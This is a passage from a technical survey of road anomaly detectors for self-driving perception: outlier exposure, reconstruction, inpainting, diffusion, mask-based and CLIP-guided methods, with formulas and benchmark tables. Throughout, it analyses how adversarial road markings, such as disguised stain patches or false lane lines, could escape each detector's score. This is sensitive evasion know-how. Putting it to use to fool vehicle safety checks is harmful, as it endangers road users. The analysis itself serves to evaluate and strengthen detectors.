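Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about unfamiliar things. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, retrained a finished Cityscapes network with a loss that has two parts:

L = (1 − λ) · average of [−log p_y] over street images + λ · average of [−(1/19)(log p₁ + … + log p₁₉)] over outliers

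The first part is the usual training loss, which falls as the probability of the correct class y rises. The second is smallest when all 19 classes are equally likely, which is also when the entropy is highest. In the three-class example, an outlier pixel with the logits (6, 2, 1) has a loss of 3.02. The loss reaches its minimum of log 3, or 1.10, only when the network gives all three classes the same probability.

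The outliers came from COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk removed every photograph that contained an object from a Cityscapes class, such as a person or a car, which left 46,751. In each of four training rounds, they mixed 297 of these into the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, with λ set to 0.9. On the Lost and Found test images, the AP of the entropy score rose from 46% to 76%, and FPR95 fell from 35% to 9%. Segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes dropped by only one percentage point.

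They used whole photographs, so the network never saw an outlier in a street. Tian and colleagues considered this a weakness and instead cut objects out of COCO and pasted them into Cityscapes images. Their detector, PEBAL, also has an extra output with which the network can decline to choose a class. The loss for a pixel with the correct class y is

−log (f_y + f_extra / a), with a = E²

where f is the network's output for a class and E is the energy. A pixel that fits a known class has a strongly negative energy, so a is large and declining earns little. For the logits in the table, a would be 81 for plain road, 64 for the marking and about 14 for the cargo, so the formula treats the marking much more like road than like cargo. Further loss terms act on the energy directly:

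street pixels: max(0, E − m_in)²

pasted pixels: max(0, m_out − E)²

Training pushes the energy of normal pixels below the limit m_in and the energy of pixels in pasted objects above the limit m_out. At test time, the anomaly score is each pixel's energy, smoothed over neighbouring pixels.

Retraining can damage what the network already does well, so Liu and colleagues left the segmentation network frozen. Their method, residual pattern learning, attaches a small block that takes the network's intermediate features and adds a correction before the final layers. On normal pixels, the block is trained to reproduce the frozen network's outputs. On pasted COCO objects, its loss is max(−E, 0), which raises the energy until it reaches zero. A second step, contrastive learning, pulls the features of normal pixels together and separates them from those of outliers. It uses both street scenes and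 unedited COCO photographs so that the result depends less on the setting. A higher weight on the outlier loss makes the detector more sensitive but also noisier. Raising this weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased the number of wrongly flagged pixels per Cityscapes image from about 4,400 to 19,800, out of 1.8 million.

All three methods train the network to be sensitive to objects, because their outliers have closed outlines and textures of their own. Odd-looking road in the street images counts as normal, so the training loss lowers its anomaly score. Outlier exposure could therefore make a detector better at finding crates but worse at finding adversarial markings than the original network.

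The detector might instead flag a printed pattern although it is flat. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that pasting in foreign objects trains detectors to look for unusual texture. As evidence, they cite familiar-looking objects, such as traffic cones and rubbish bins, that detectors miss in the lane. If they are right, a printed pattern with an unfamiliar texture might trigger the detector. The results of their own method, which pastes objects from Cityscapes onto the road, support their argument only in part. Their detector has the highest AP in their comparison on RoadAnomaly21, at 97%, but on RoadObstacle21 it reaches 91%, behind several detectors they criticize. In any case, a patch designed to look like a road repair would have less foreign texture than a sofa. The outcome probably depends on the other images in the training set, which developers can change, for example by adding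 flat patches as outliers.

Changes in weather can cause false alarms. In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) added artificial smog to street images and found that PEBAL then gave high anomaly scores to ordinary classes, because it could not distinguish a change in conditions from a new kind of object. A carmaker that sees many false alarms on foggy mornings will raise the detection threshold, and weak responses to markings will be the first to fall below it.

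### The 2021 results and what followed

Chan and colleagues published the first results on RoadObstacle21 with the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark in 2021, comparing the main types of score on real road photographs. The table also gives their results on the older Lost and Found images, excluding sequences where the obstacles are people or bicycles. Missed obstacles and false alarms are counted at the most lenient overlap limit, 0.25.

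| Detector | AP, RoadObstacle21 | FPR95, RoadObstacle21 | Obstacles missed, of 388 | False alarms in 327 images | AP, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.7% | 16.6% | 255 | 1,494 | 30.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.9% | 13.1% | 293 | 1,101 | 55.0% |
| Embedding density | 0.8% | 46.4% | 145 | 10,972 | 61.7% |
| Maximized entropy | 85.1% | 0.8% | 136 | 151 | 77.9% |

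Embedding density, the flow-based score of Blum and colleagues, did almost no better than chance on RoadObstacle21, where random scores would have an AP of about 0.3%. It missed hardly more obstacles than maximized entropy, but it raised about 34 false alarms per image. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the varied road surfaces, which differ from those in Cityscapes. On Lost and Found, which was filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, embedding density had twice the AP of maximum softmax. Part of the gap between the scores may come from the segmentation networks, since embedding density used an older and less accurate one than the other three scores.

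The two feature-based rows are the most interesting for detecting adversarial markings. A score that raises 34 alarms per image on unfamiliar asphalt would quite possibly react to a dirty road patch too, but nobody could tell that alarm from the others. Roads that closely resemble the training images produce fewer false alarms, so a feature-based score might be usable there. A carmaker could try to create those conditions by fitting the density to the roads its cars drive on.

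Computing time is another obstacle. On the same graphics card, the maximum softmax score took 1.2 seconds per image and maximized entropy took 1.1, with most of that time spent on the segmentation itself. Embedding density took 11 seconds and the Mahalanobis distance took 64. None of these programs was built for speed, but the output-based scores are already closer to the speed a moving car needs.

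The choice of outliers also mattered a lot. A network that Chan and colleagues trained to recognize the void regions of Cityscapes, instead of COCO photographs, reached an AP of only 9.2%. PEBAL, which trains on pasted objects, later scored 92% on Fishyscapes Static, where the anomalies are also pasted, but only 5% on RoadObstacle21. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to the change of setting. Their residual method reached 85.9% on RoadObstacle21, about the same as maximized entropy, and had an FPR95 of 0.58%.

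These figures have since been surpassed. In a July 2026 comparison by Mu and colleagues, a method called MultiShiftSeg has the highest AP on RoadObstacle21, at 95.3%. Several others exceed 93%, many of them built on networks that predict whole object masks. FPR95 has improved even more, from 0.8% to MultiShiftSeg's 0.07%, which raises precision at 95% recall on this dataset from roughly a quarter to about four fifths.

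Most of that improvement comes from fewer false positives on the road. RoadObstacle21 includes dirty and snowy roads, so a detector that flags only 0.07% of its road pixels has to give low scores to nearly every stain and odd patch of surface. The dirty road patch imitates that kind of surface. The best current detectors may therefore be less likely to flag it than embedding density was in 2021, even though they are far better at finding lost cargo.

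## Anomaly scores from redrawing the road

Some detectors generate a picture of what the road should look like and compare it with the camera image. The more the two differ at a pixel, the higher its anomaly score. This could work well against adversarial markings, because a generator trained on ordinary asphalt should leave the marking out even if the segmentation network confidently labels it as road and output-based scores stay low. The detector still misses the marking if the generator reproduces it or the comparison treats the difference as unimportant. Real asphalt never matches a generated picture exactly, so most developers train the comparison to ignore some differences on the road surface.

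### Compressing small squares of asphalt

Clement Creusot and Asim Munawar of IBM Research proposed an early version of this approach in *Real-time small obstacle detection on highways using compressive RBM road reconstruction* (2015). Their network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, compresses a small square of road into a few numbers and rebuilds the square from them. It trains only on empty road, so the numbers can encode little besides ordinary asphalt. The anomaly score is the absolute difference between the original square and the rebuilt one. Lis, Nakka and colleagues reimplemented the method for comparison in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019), using 8 by 8 pixel squares and 20 numbers for each.

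Suppose a network redraws road images of four pixels, and ordinary asphalt varies only in overall brightness. The network then keeps only the average of the four pixels and gives every rebuilt pixel that value.

| Square | Brightness of the four pixels | Rebuilt value | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean asphalt | 80, 82, 78, 80 | 80 | 1 |
| Edge of a pale stain | 80, 80, 120, 120 | 100 | 20 |
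| Inside the stain | 120, 122, 118, 120 | 120 | 1 |

Only the edge of the stain scores high. Lis and colleagues likewise found that the method detected little more than the edges of real obstacles. Much of a dirty road patch would probably score high because its irregular pattern has many edges, while an evenly pale rectangle would score high only along its outline.

Pinggera and colleagues criticized a detector of this type for its sensitivity to flat objects. That sensitivity would help detect adversarial markings, but the network reacts to so much else that a car could hardly use it. Vojir, Sipka and colleagues (2021), in *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling*, measured an FPR95 of 85% for it on the road area of Lost and Found.

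The IBM researchers Munawar and Creusot tried to remove part of this sensitivity in *Structural Inpainting of Road Patches for Anomaly Detection*. They trained a related network to fill in lane markings and expansion joints where the context suggests them, so that the detector would not report them. Such a network would probably also fill in a false lane line that continues a real one. A false line across an otherwise empty lane would be harder to predict, so the detector might still report it.

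### Drawing the scene from its labels

Lis and colleagues noticed that networks which compress and rebuild an image tend to produce a blurrier copy of it, anomalies included. They therefore gave the generator only the labels:

1. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel.
2. A generator trained on Cityscapes draws a street scene from this label map alone.
3. A discrepancy network receives the photograph, the drawing and the label map, and outputs an anomaly score for each pixel.

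The segmentation network has no label for a crate, so the generator draws something else in its place. For a dirty road patch, the network probably outputs "road", and the generator draws clean asphalt because the label map holds no information about stains. The photograph and the drawing then differ across the whole patch, and whether the patch gets a high anomaly score depends on the discrepancy network.

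Lis and colleagues trained that network without any unknown objects. They swapped the labels of randomly chosen objects in Cityscapes images for other classes and had the generator draw the scene from the altered labels. The network learned to mark the pixels of the altered objects. According to the paper's appendix, the procedure changes only foreground objects, so the road kept its correct label in every training image. The target output for the road was therefore always "no discrepancy", even though the generated asphalt lacked the real road's cracks, stains and repairs. The network may have learned to ignore the kind of difference that a dirty road patch produces. This is an inference from the training method, since Lis and colleagues did not test flat markings.

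The detector from Lis and colleagues wrongly flagged a fence and a dark sky, both of known classes, because they looked unlike the training images. It might flag a sufficiently strange road surface for the same reason. But it missed hay that the segmentation network had labelled as vegetation, and a patch that imitates a road repair is more like the hay. A variant without the redrawn image remained competitive, so part of the evidence seems to come from labels that do not fit the photograph, but the label "road" does fit a dirty road patch. Lis and colleagues also used redrawing to recognize images altered to produce a completely wrong label map, which is much easier than detecting such a patch.

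Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, combined this approach with measures of uncertainty in a detector called SynBoost. It gives the comparison network the softmax entropy, the gap between the two highest class probabilities, and a perceptual difference:

V = Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) · ‖Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(r)‖₁

Here x is a pixel of the photograph and r is the same pixel of the drawing. Fᵢ is the features in layer i of a standard image recognition network, and Mᵢ is the number of elements in that layer. The drawing of a correctly labelled car may have the wrong colour, so Di Biase and colleagues chose this measure to compare content and spatial structure instead of colour and texture. A dirty road patch differs from clean asphalt mainly in colour and texture, but the early layers of such networks respond to texture, so the patch might still raise V a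 little.

Di Biase and colleagues also used the void regions of Cityscapes as examples of anomalies. SynBoost reached an AP of 43% on the hidden Lost and Found images of Fishyscapes, compared with 6% for their own version of the label-swapping method. On the public images, AP fell from 55% to 39% without the uncertainty maps, and to 15% without the void examples as well. Neither the uncertainty maps nor the void examples would help much with a patch that the segmentation network confidently labels as road.

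Ohgushi, Horiguchi and Yamanaka (2020), in *Road Obstacle Detection Method Based on an Autoencoder with Semantic Segmentation*, trained only on normal road scenes and tested on highways and on Lost and Found. Their score combines a perceptual difference with the softmax entropy. It needs no comparison network trained on altered objects, so it would avoid a learned tendency to ignore asphalt, although the perceptual difference has its own weakness with texture.

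### Erasing the road and filling it in

A generator that works from labels draws asphalt in the style of its training images, so it works poorly on roads that look different. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) takes the appearance of the road from the image itself. The method cuts out a 200 by 200 pixel square, and an inpainting network, which fills gaps in photographs, redraws it from the surrounding 400 by 400 pixels. The square moves by less than a third of its width at a time until it has covered the drivable area, and the method averages the overlapping results. A crate that fits inside a square disappears because the surrounding pixels show no sign of it.

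A dirty road patch is too large for this. In the earlier example with the Lost and Found camera, the longest of Sato and colleagues' patches is about 1,240 pixels wide at the near end, 270 pixels wide at the far end and 216 pixels high. Many of the squares then have more patch on both sides, so the inpainting network would probably continue the stains, and the redrawn road would differ little from the photograph. Lis and colleagues similarly mention that the network can recreate an obstacle if part of it lies outside the square. The narrow white sticker from the Tesla tests should disappear completely from the redrawn road. But it is only about two pixels wide at 10 m, and the method blurs the photograph before the comparison, so it might still miss the sticker.

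When the inpainting produces clean asphalt, the result again depends on a discrepancy network. Lis and colleagues trained theirs on Cityscapes images with people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs pasted onto the road, so that it would respond to objects and ignore inpainting flaws caused by lane markings and road texture. They also blurred the training images and added noise, because the network otherwise raised false alarms on rough asphalt.

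Their tests with parts of the method removed show how much depends on this training:

| Version | AP on the Road Obstacles images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% | 2.3% |
| Drawing from labels instead of inpainting | 69.9% | 8.4% |
| No redrawing, two copies of the photograph | 81.9% | 2.8% |
| Plain pixel difference, no discrepancy network | 15.3% | 40.2% |

The third row matters most for adversarial markings. Its network received the same photograph twice and so had nothing to compare, yet its AP was less than three percentage points below the full method's. It must have learned to recognize things that look like pasted objects. A patch disguised as a road repair does not look like a pasted pedestrian or traffic sign, so the full detector would probably give it a low score too.

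A plain pixel difference would respond to any visible marking, and it works on surfaces that hardly vary. *Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning based Image Completion* (2018) cuts out parts of images of decorated plastic components and fills them in, and the pixel error is enough to find visible flaws. The last row of the table shows the drawback of using this method on a road.

### A network that can draw only road

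Vojir and colleagues' own detector, JSR-Net, does not generate whole scenes. It takes features from a fixed segmentation network, compresses them to four numbers per location and rebuilds the image from those. The training loss falls when the network rebuilds road accurately and everything else badly. JSR-Net compares the two images by structural similarity (SSIM) in windows of 11 by 11 pixels:

SSIM = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / [(μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂)]

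For a window u in the rebuilt image and v in the original, μ is the average brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, σ² is the variance and σᵤᵥ is the covariance. The constants are c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009. The error is 1 − SSIM.

If the network rebuilds the road as an even grey of 0.40, clean asphalt with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.02 has an error of 0.31. Lightening the asphalt evenly to 0.50 raises the error only to 0.32. The error responds strongly to a stained pattern, reaching 0.88 for one with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.08. However, coarse but harmless asphalt with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05 already has an error of 0.74. A small fusion network therefore combines the error with the segmentation network's logits.

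JSR-Net is more promising than the other methods here because of its training data. Vojir and colleagues paint up to ten random polygons onto the road in each training image, fill them with a random colour or a piece of the surroundings, such as a building, and label them as anomalies. Without this step, the average AP over four datasets fell from 83% to 61%. JSR-Net learns from flat shapes on asphalt, though most are far more conspicuous than grey stains and none is larger than 256 by 256 pixels. Vojir and colleagues report that it still raises false alarms on long cracks and lane markings. It might also flag a false lane line, but a car could not tell that alarm from one raised by a genuine line.

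### Redrawing to cancel alarms

Vojíř and Matas (2023), in *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches*, regard such alarms on lane markings as errors and use inpainting to remove them. Their detector, DaCUP, first finds regions that a network like JSR-Net reconstructs poorly. An inpainting network then fills them in from their surroundings. If the result resembles the photograph, DaCUP treats this as a sign that the region is normal, since its surroundings were enough to predict it.

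Whether redrawing the road exposes a dirty road patch depends on how much of the patch the first stage masks. If the mask covers the entire patch, the inpainting network fills it with clean asphalt to match the surroundings, so the redrawn image still differs from the original. If the mask covers only the most conspicuous stains, the network can fill them in to match the rest of the patch, and the alarm may disappear. The same could happen to a false lane line if the first stage flags only part of it.

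DaCUP also measures how far the features of each location lie from the average of all road in the current image. This helps on unfamiliar surfaces, because the road itself sets the standard. But a large marking shifts that average. Let r be the features of clean asphalt, p those of the patch, and q the patch's share of the visible road. The average is (1 − q)r + qp, which gives these distances:

clean asphalt: q · ‖p − r‖

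patch: (1 − q) · ‖p − r‖

If the patch covers a quarter of the road, it is three times as far from the average as clean asphalt is. If it covers half, the two distances are equal, and if it covers more than half, the clean asphalt looks more unusual than the patch. A patch wider than the car's lane covers more of the visible road as the car approaches.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, used in many image generators, learn to remove noise from their training images. To find an anomaly, a detector adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. A model trained only on normal images should restore normal content. *DiffusionAD* (2023) then uses a second network to compare the restored image with the original. The noise level is hard to set. *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the main difficulty as removing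 anomalies while preserving the structure of the image. On a road, the noise would have to be strong enough to erase blotches across a whole lane but weak enough to preserve the real lane lines.

Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, note that detectors of this kind mostly serve medicine and industrial inspection, while driving images are larger and more varied. Restoring an image also takes many steps in sequence. Their detector, DOoD, skips the redrawing and applies diffusion to the features of a segmentation network. It adds random noise ε to the features of one location, and a small network trained on Cityscapes estimates that noise as ε̂. The score is the negative cosine of the angle between the two:

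e = −(ε̂ · ε) / (‖ε̂‖ ‖ε‖)

For familiar features, the estimated noise points in nearly the same direction as the real noise, so the score is close to −1. The angle between them is wider for unfamiliar features, which raises the score. For example, if the real noise is (1, 0), an estimate of (0.9, 0.1) gives −0.99 and an estimate of (0.3, 0.9) gives −0.32. DOoD adds up the scores from 25 noise levels, giving the stronger levels more weight.

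Galesso and colleagues also tried a more common type of diffusion network, which takes neighbouring locations into account. Its scores could be correct at the edges of an anomalous object but too low inside it, because the network could infer the interior from its neighbours. On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 internet photographs collected by Lis, Nakka and colleagues in 2019, this network reached an AP of 67%, against 85% for DOoD, which treats each location separately. A dirty road patch would give the common type of network even more neighbours to infer from. DOoD should respond to a patch whose features differ from those of Cityscapes asphalt, but harmless repairs could also raise its score.

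### Accuracy and speed

The table shows results on two tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the second of which uses Lost and Found images. Vojíř and Matas published all the figures except those for DOoD. They timed the methods on one graphics card with 1280 by 720 pixel images.

| Detector | AP, RoadObstacle21 | FPR95, RoadObstacle21 | AP, Lost and Found | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing from labels (2019) | 37.7% | 4.7% | 57.1% | 0.65 |
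| Road inpainting (2020) | 54.1% | 47.1% | 82.9% | not given |
| SynBoost (2021) | 71.3% | 3.2% | 81.7% | 1.62 |
| JSR-Net (2021) | 28.1% | 28.9% | 74.2% | 0.09 |
| DaCUP (2023) | 81.5% | 1.1% | 81.4% | 0.80 |
| DOoD (2024) | 64.3% | 2.6% | 79.5% | not given |

On RoadObstacle21, none of these methods matches the AP of maximized entropy, let alone that of the best detectors of 2026. Here too, DaCUP improved on the label-map method partly by suppressing harmless surface differences, and this suppression may also hide a dirty road patch.

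Speed matters because Sato and colleagues' simulated patches took only about 0.9 seconds to work. At 45 mph, a car travels 13 m while the label-map method processes one image and 33 m while SynBoost does. A detector could start while the patch is still far ahead, but the patch would then be small in the image and its pattern would be hard to see. Newer hardware shortens these times, yet *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes reconstruction methods as computationally demanding and less suitable for real-time use. JSR-Net is the exception at 0.09 seconds, but it has the lowest AP of the six methods on RoadObstacle21.

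## Detectors built on object masks, foundation models and language

Many of the best detectors of 2025 and 2026 score whole regions instead of single pixels. Others take their features from foundation models, networks trained on very large general image collections, or compare parts of the image with text. These changes have made detectors better at outlining lost cargo and ignoring harmless background. A flat marking resembles both, since it is unusual but looks like part of the road.

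### Regions that no known class claims

Mask2Former, the segmentation network behind many of these detectors, works with a fixed number of queries, for example 100. Each query n outputs a mask mₙ, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and a set of class probabilities pₙ, including one for "no known class". The score of class k at a pixel adds up the votes of all queries:

L_k = p₁(k)·m₁ + p₂(k)·m₂ + … + p₁₀₀(k)·m₁₀₀

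Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores need not add up to 1. If no mask of a known class covers a pixel, all 19 scores are close to zero, so the network can in effect assign the pixel to none of the known classes.

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, found that most queries specialize in one class. When they switched off every query except the specialist for a class, accuracy hardly changed for most classes and fell only for rare ones such as trains and buses. They therefore treat the network as 19 separate yes-or-no classifiers and define an anomaly as a pixel that all of them reject ("rejected by all", or RbA):

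s = −(tanh L₁ + tanh L₂ + … + tanh L₁₉)

Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, use a simpler score in their detector Mask2Anomaly:

s = 1 − max L_k

The table compares the two with invented class scores for a network with three classes.

| Pixel | Class scores (road, sidewalk, car) | One minus highest score | Rejected by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain road | 0.97, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.76 |
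| Edge between road and sidewalk | 0.50, 0.48, 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.91 |
| Marking, weakly covered by the road mask | 0.80, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.71 |
| Cargo | 0.10, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.90 | −0.15 |

With the simpler score, any threshold that catches the marking also flags the road edge. RbA avoids this because it adds the votes for road and sidewalk, which makes a weak response to a marking easier to separate from ordinary uncertainty. However, the marking's RbA score is still less than a tenth of the way from that of plain road to that of cargo, and the difference from plain road would disappear if the road mask covered the marking as firmly as it covers plain asphalt.

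The road mask will probably cover most markings. Cityscapes labels painted lines as road, so training rewards a mask that includes them. Nayal and colleagues also note that training on whole regions makes the predictions smooth, and a smooth road mask would tend to include scattered stains. Even real objects often end up inside the mask of a known class. In *Maskomaly*, Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023) found that this happened to more than half of the anomalous pixels in the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes.

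Maskomaly therefore combines two scores, without any further training of the network:

reject = min over known-class queries of (1 − mₙ · max pₙ)

accept = max over anomaly queries of (mₙ · pₙ(no known class))

s = 0.6 · reject + 0.4 · accept

The anomaly queries are those whose masks overlapped well with the anomalies in a small validation set. Because those anomalies were objects, the accept score is unlikely to help detect a stain.

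Rai and colleagues argue that masks are better suited to anomalies because they capture whole objects. Their detector also sets the anomaly score to zero in background regions such as vegetation, but keeps it on countable objects and on the road. This step would keep the score for a marking in the lane but set it to zero for any part that runs onto the sidewalk.

### Gaps in the road mask

The detector RAAS, from *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, looks for places on the road that the network did not recognize as road. It uses an unmodified Mask2Former trained on Cityscapes and works in five steps:

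1. It computes the Maskomaly score for every pixel.
2. It takes the mask of query 20, which the developers found to correspond to the road, and keeps the pixels with a value above 0.5.
3. It traces the outline of this mask and fills it in, which gives a polygon without holes.
4. Any pixel inside the polygon but outside the road mask belongs to a gap, and each connected gap becomes a candidate anomaly.
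5. It cuts out the image patch for each candidate and passes it to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to measure how well a picture fits a description.

CLIP compares the patch with 19 descriptions, one per Cityscapes class, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If any description gets a probability above 0.8, RAAS dismisses the candidate. Otherwise, it gives the whole gap an anomaly score of 0.99. A second version adds general descriptions, such as "something unusual in a driving scene".

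RAAS does best on small things on the road. The table shows results on the public validation images for Maskomaly and for RAAS without the general descriptions.

| Dataset | AP, Maskomaly | AP, RAAS | FPR95, Maskomaly | FPR95, RAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 17.2% | 67.4% | 35.7% | 11.2% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 53.1% | 65.4% | 40.9% | 31.6% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 94.1% | 92.8% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
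| RoadObstacle21 | 88.5% | 93.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

The general descriptions raise AP on Lost and Found to 75.0% and change almost nothing on the other datasets.

A gap does not need height, so RAAS could in principle flag a flat marking. Its tests included no flat markings, but its formulas can be used to work out a score. Suppose the road mask covers the marking with a value of 0.6, the mask's query gives the class road a probability of 0.99, and no other query responds. Then there is no gap, so CLIP never receives the patch and the marking keeps its Maskomaly score of 0.6 × (1 − 0.594), or 0.24. With a mask value of 0.97, the score would be only 0.02.

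If the mask value drops to 0.3, the marking becomes a gap, and the outcome depends on CLIP. One of the 19 descriptions is for road, and it probably fits a sheet disguised as a road repair better than the other 18 do. CLIP's softmax also makes the scores relative, so a strange patch of asphalt can score above 0.8 for "road" because it looks even less like a bus or a traffic light. The general descriptions give CLIP an alternative, but one of them refers to "an unexpected object on the road", which fits a crate better than a stain.

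The RAAS paper is inconsistent about the score of a dismissed gap. In the text the gap receives a score of 0.05, but in the formula it keeps its Maskomaly score, which is 0.42 in this example. The second version would be better for detecting markings, because a later processing stage could still use the weak signal.

RAAS may also miss markings that are very wide or very thin. Filling in an outline closes only holes with road on every side. On a narrow street, a patch 5.4 m wide, like those of Sato and colleagues, could reach the edge of the road mask. The missing area would then lie outside the outline, and RAAS would not treat it as a gap. A sticker 1 cm wide is probably too thin to leave a hole in the mask.

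### Comparing road features with words

VL-Anomaly uses language during training too. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, built it to reduce false alarms on normal background such as road surface, sky and vegetation. They start from Mask2Anomaly and write a prompt for each class that consists of 16 adjustable vectors followed by the name of the class. CLIP's text encoder converts each prompt into a vector t_k. For a pixel with features v and the correct class y, the training loss is

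−log [exp(sim(v, t_y)/τ) / (exp(sim(v, t₁)/τ) + … + exp(sim(v, t₁₉)/τ))]

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a learned constant. The loss falls as the pixel's features move closer to the text for its own class and away from the others. A second loss of the same form does this for the mask queries.

At test time, VL-Anomaly combines three measures of how well a pixel fits class k:

s = 1 − max over k of (0.7 · confidence + 0.2 · text similarity + 0.1 · image similarity)

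The confidence is computed from the masks and class probabilities, and the text similarity from the aligned features. The image similarity compares the whole photograph with each prompt, so it is the same for every pixel and cannot locate a marking.

The loss treats every road pixel in Cityscapes alike, so it pulls the features of stains, repairs, arrows and clean asphalt towards the same text. If this works as intended, an adversarial marking that resembles any of them also ends up near the word "road". Even if the marking's similarity to "road" did fall by 0.5, the anomaly score would rise by only 0.1, while a confident road label from the network lowers the score by nearly 0.7.

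He and colleagues report large AP gains over their Mask2Anomaly baseline, from 88.7% to 95.1% on RoadAnomaly21 and from 46.0% to 69.5% on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes. On RoadObstacle21, AP falls from 93.3% to 91.0% and FPR95 worsens from 0.2% to 0.6%.

VL-Anomaly's gains over Mask2Anomaly may be smaller than they look. On the public Lost and Found images, which He and colleagues used, the RAAS paper reports an AP of 69.4% for Mask2Anomaly, practically the same as VL-Anomaly's. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.5% for Mask2Anomaly on RoadAnomaly21. He and colleagues' baseline scores may come from the harder hidden test images, or they may differ because the team retrained Mask2Anomaly without its refinement step. The scores that count whole objects hardly differ, with an average F1 on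 RoadObstacle21 of 70.1% for VL-Anomaly and 69.8% for the baseline. The results therefore do not show how strongly the language training suppresses responses to the road surface, which was one of its purposes.

### Whole objects from general-purpose models

Zheng and colleagues want anomalies to be "meaningful objects or structures, rather than arbitrary regions of the image". Their detector feeds the RbA scores into the Segment Anything Model, a general network that outlines objects when prompted. It also multiplies the scores by a cleaned-up road mask, which removes alarms outside the road. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, this raised RbA's AP from 70.8% to 76.1% and lowered its FPR95 from 6.3% to 3.5%.

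Zheng and colleagues' clean-up formula shrinks the road mask and then expands it, which removes stray specks but cannot fill holes, although they write that it fills small ones. If the program follows the formula, a marking that leaves a hole in the mask gets a score of zero in the filtered map. The network that combines the filtered and unfiltered scores still receives the marking's original score, so the signal isn't lost entirely, but that network was trained to outline pasted objects, not stains.

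*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) relies on Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around objects described in words. When the team simply took the scores of residual pattern learning and treated everything outside the boxes as normal, AP on RoadObstacle21 fell from 96.9% to 77.1%, because Grounding DINO missed some obstacles. The final version adds measures of uncertainty to the box detector and learns separate thresholds for pixels inside and outside the boxes.

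Combined with RbA, this raised the average F1 on RoadObstacle21 from 60.9% to 89.9% and cut FPR95 from 0.5% to 0.05%. The second threshold applies to a marking that gets no box. Because this threshold is meant to suppress background noise, it could reject a response that would have exceeded a single threshold for the whole image. However, a bright printed sheet with a clear outline might get a box, and the more sensitive threshold would then apply to it.

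### Features that do not depend on the 19 classes

Training a network only to separate the 19 Cityscapes classes does not reward it for distinguishing one kind of asphalt from another. DINOv2, a vision model, was trained on internet-scale data without a fixed list of classes, so its features may well encode an odd texture that a Cityscapes network has learned to ignore. Some of this information could be lost when developers adapt the features to road scenes for a real detector.

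The idea has worked well for small objects. In the comparison by Mu and colleagues, PixOOD, a detector built on DINOv2, has an AP of 93.6% on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, against 70.8% for RbA. But PixOOD's FPR95 is 54% on the varied internet photographs of RoadAnomaly21, which suggests that the features also respond to many harmless things.

A detector with good features can still miss an anomaly if its final decision depends on the known classes. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* extracts features from each image with a large network, InternImage, and groups them into five clusters. It flags a cluster if more than 30% of its pixels have a maximum logit below 1.5. A dirty road patch might form its own cluster, since it covers a large area with an unusual texture. But if the network gives the patch's pixels a high logit for road, the method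 treats the cluster as normal. Its results are also weak, with an AP of 50% and an FPR95 of 62% on the 60 images of RoadAnomaly.

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* offers a more promising way to use features. Its score is the ratio of two likelihoods, that of a pixel's features h among unknown objects and that among known classes. Estimating either one directly is hard, so the method trains a small classifier to separate street pixels from pasted objects. If both groups are equally common in training, Bayes' rule gives

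p(h | unknown) / p(h | known) = P(unknown | h) / P(known | h)

The classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each side, e_known and e_unknown, and the method adds 1 to both:

ratio = (e_unknown + 1) / (e_known + 1)

Suppose plain road has evidence of 99 for "known" and 0 for "unknown", which gives a ratio of 0.01. Cargo with 0 and 49 has a ratio of 50. A marking whose features resemble neither group might have little evidence on either side, say 3 and 1. Its ratio is 0.5, far below that of cargo but 50 times that of plain road. An ordinary classifier could be confidently wrong about such a pixel, and the paper shows this in a one-dimensional example. Averaged over five benchmark datasets, the method reaches an AP of 90.9% and an FPR95 of 2.5%.

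This could help against markings with unfamiliar features. It would help less against a marking that convincingly imitates a road repair, because the classifier's Cityscapes training images include real repairs as examples of normal road.

### Whether better scores mean lower sensitivity to markings

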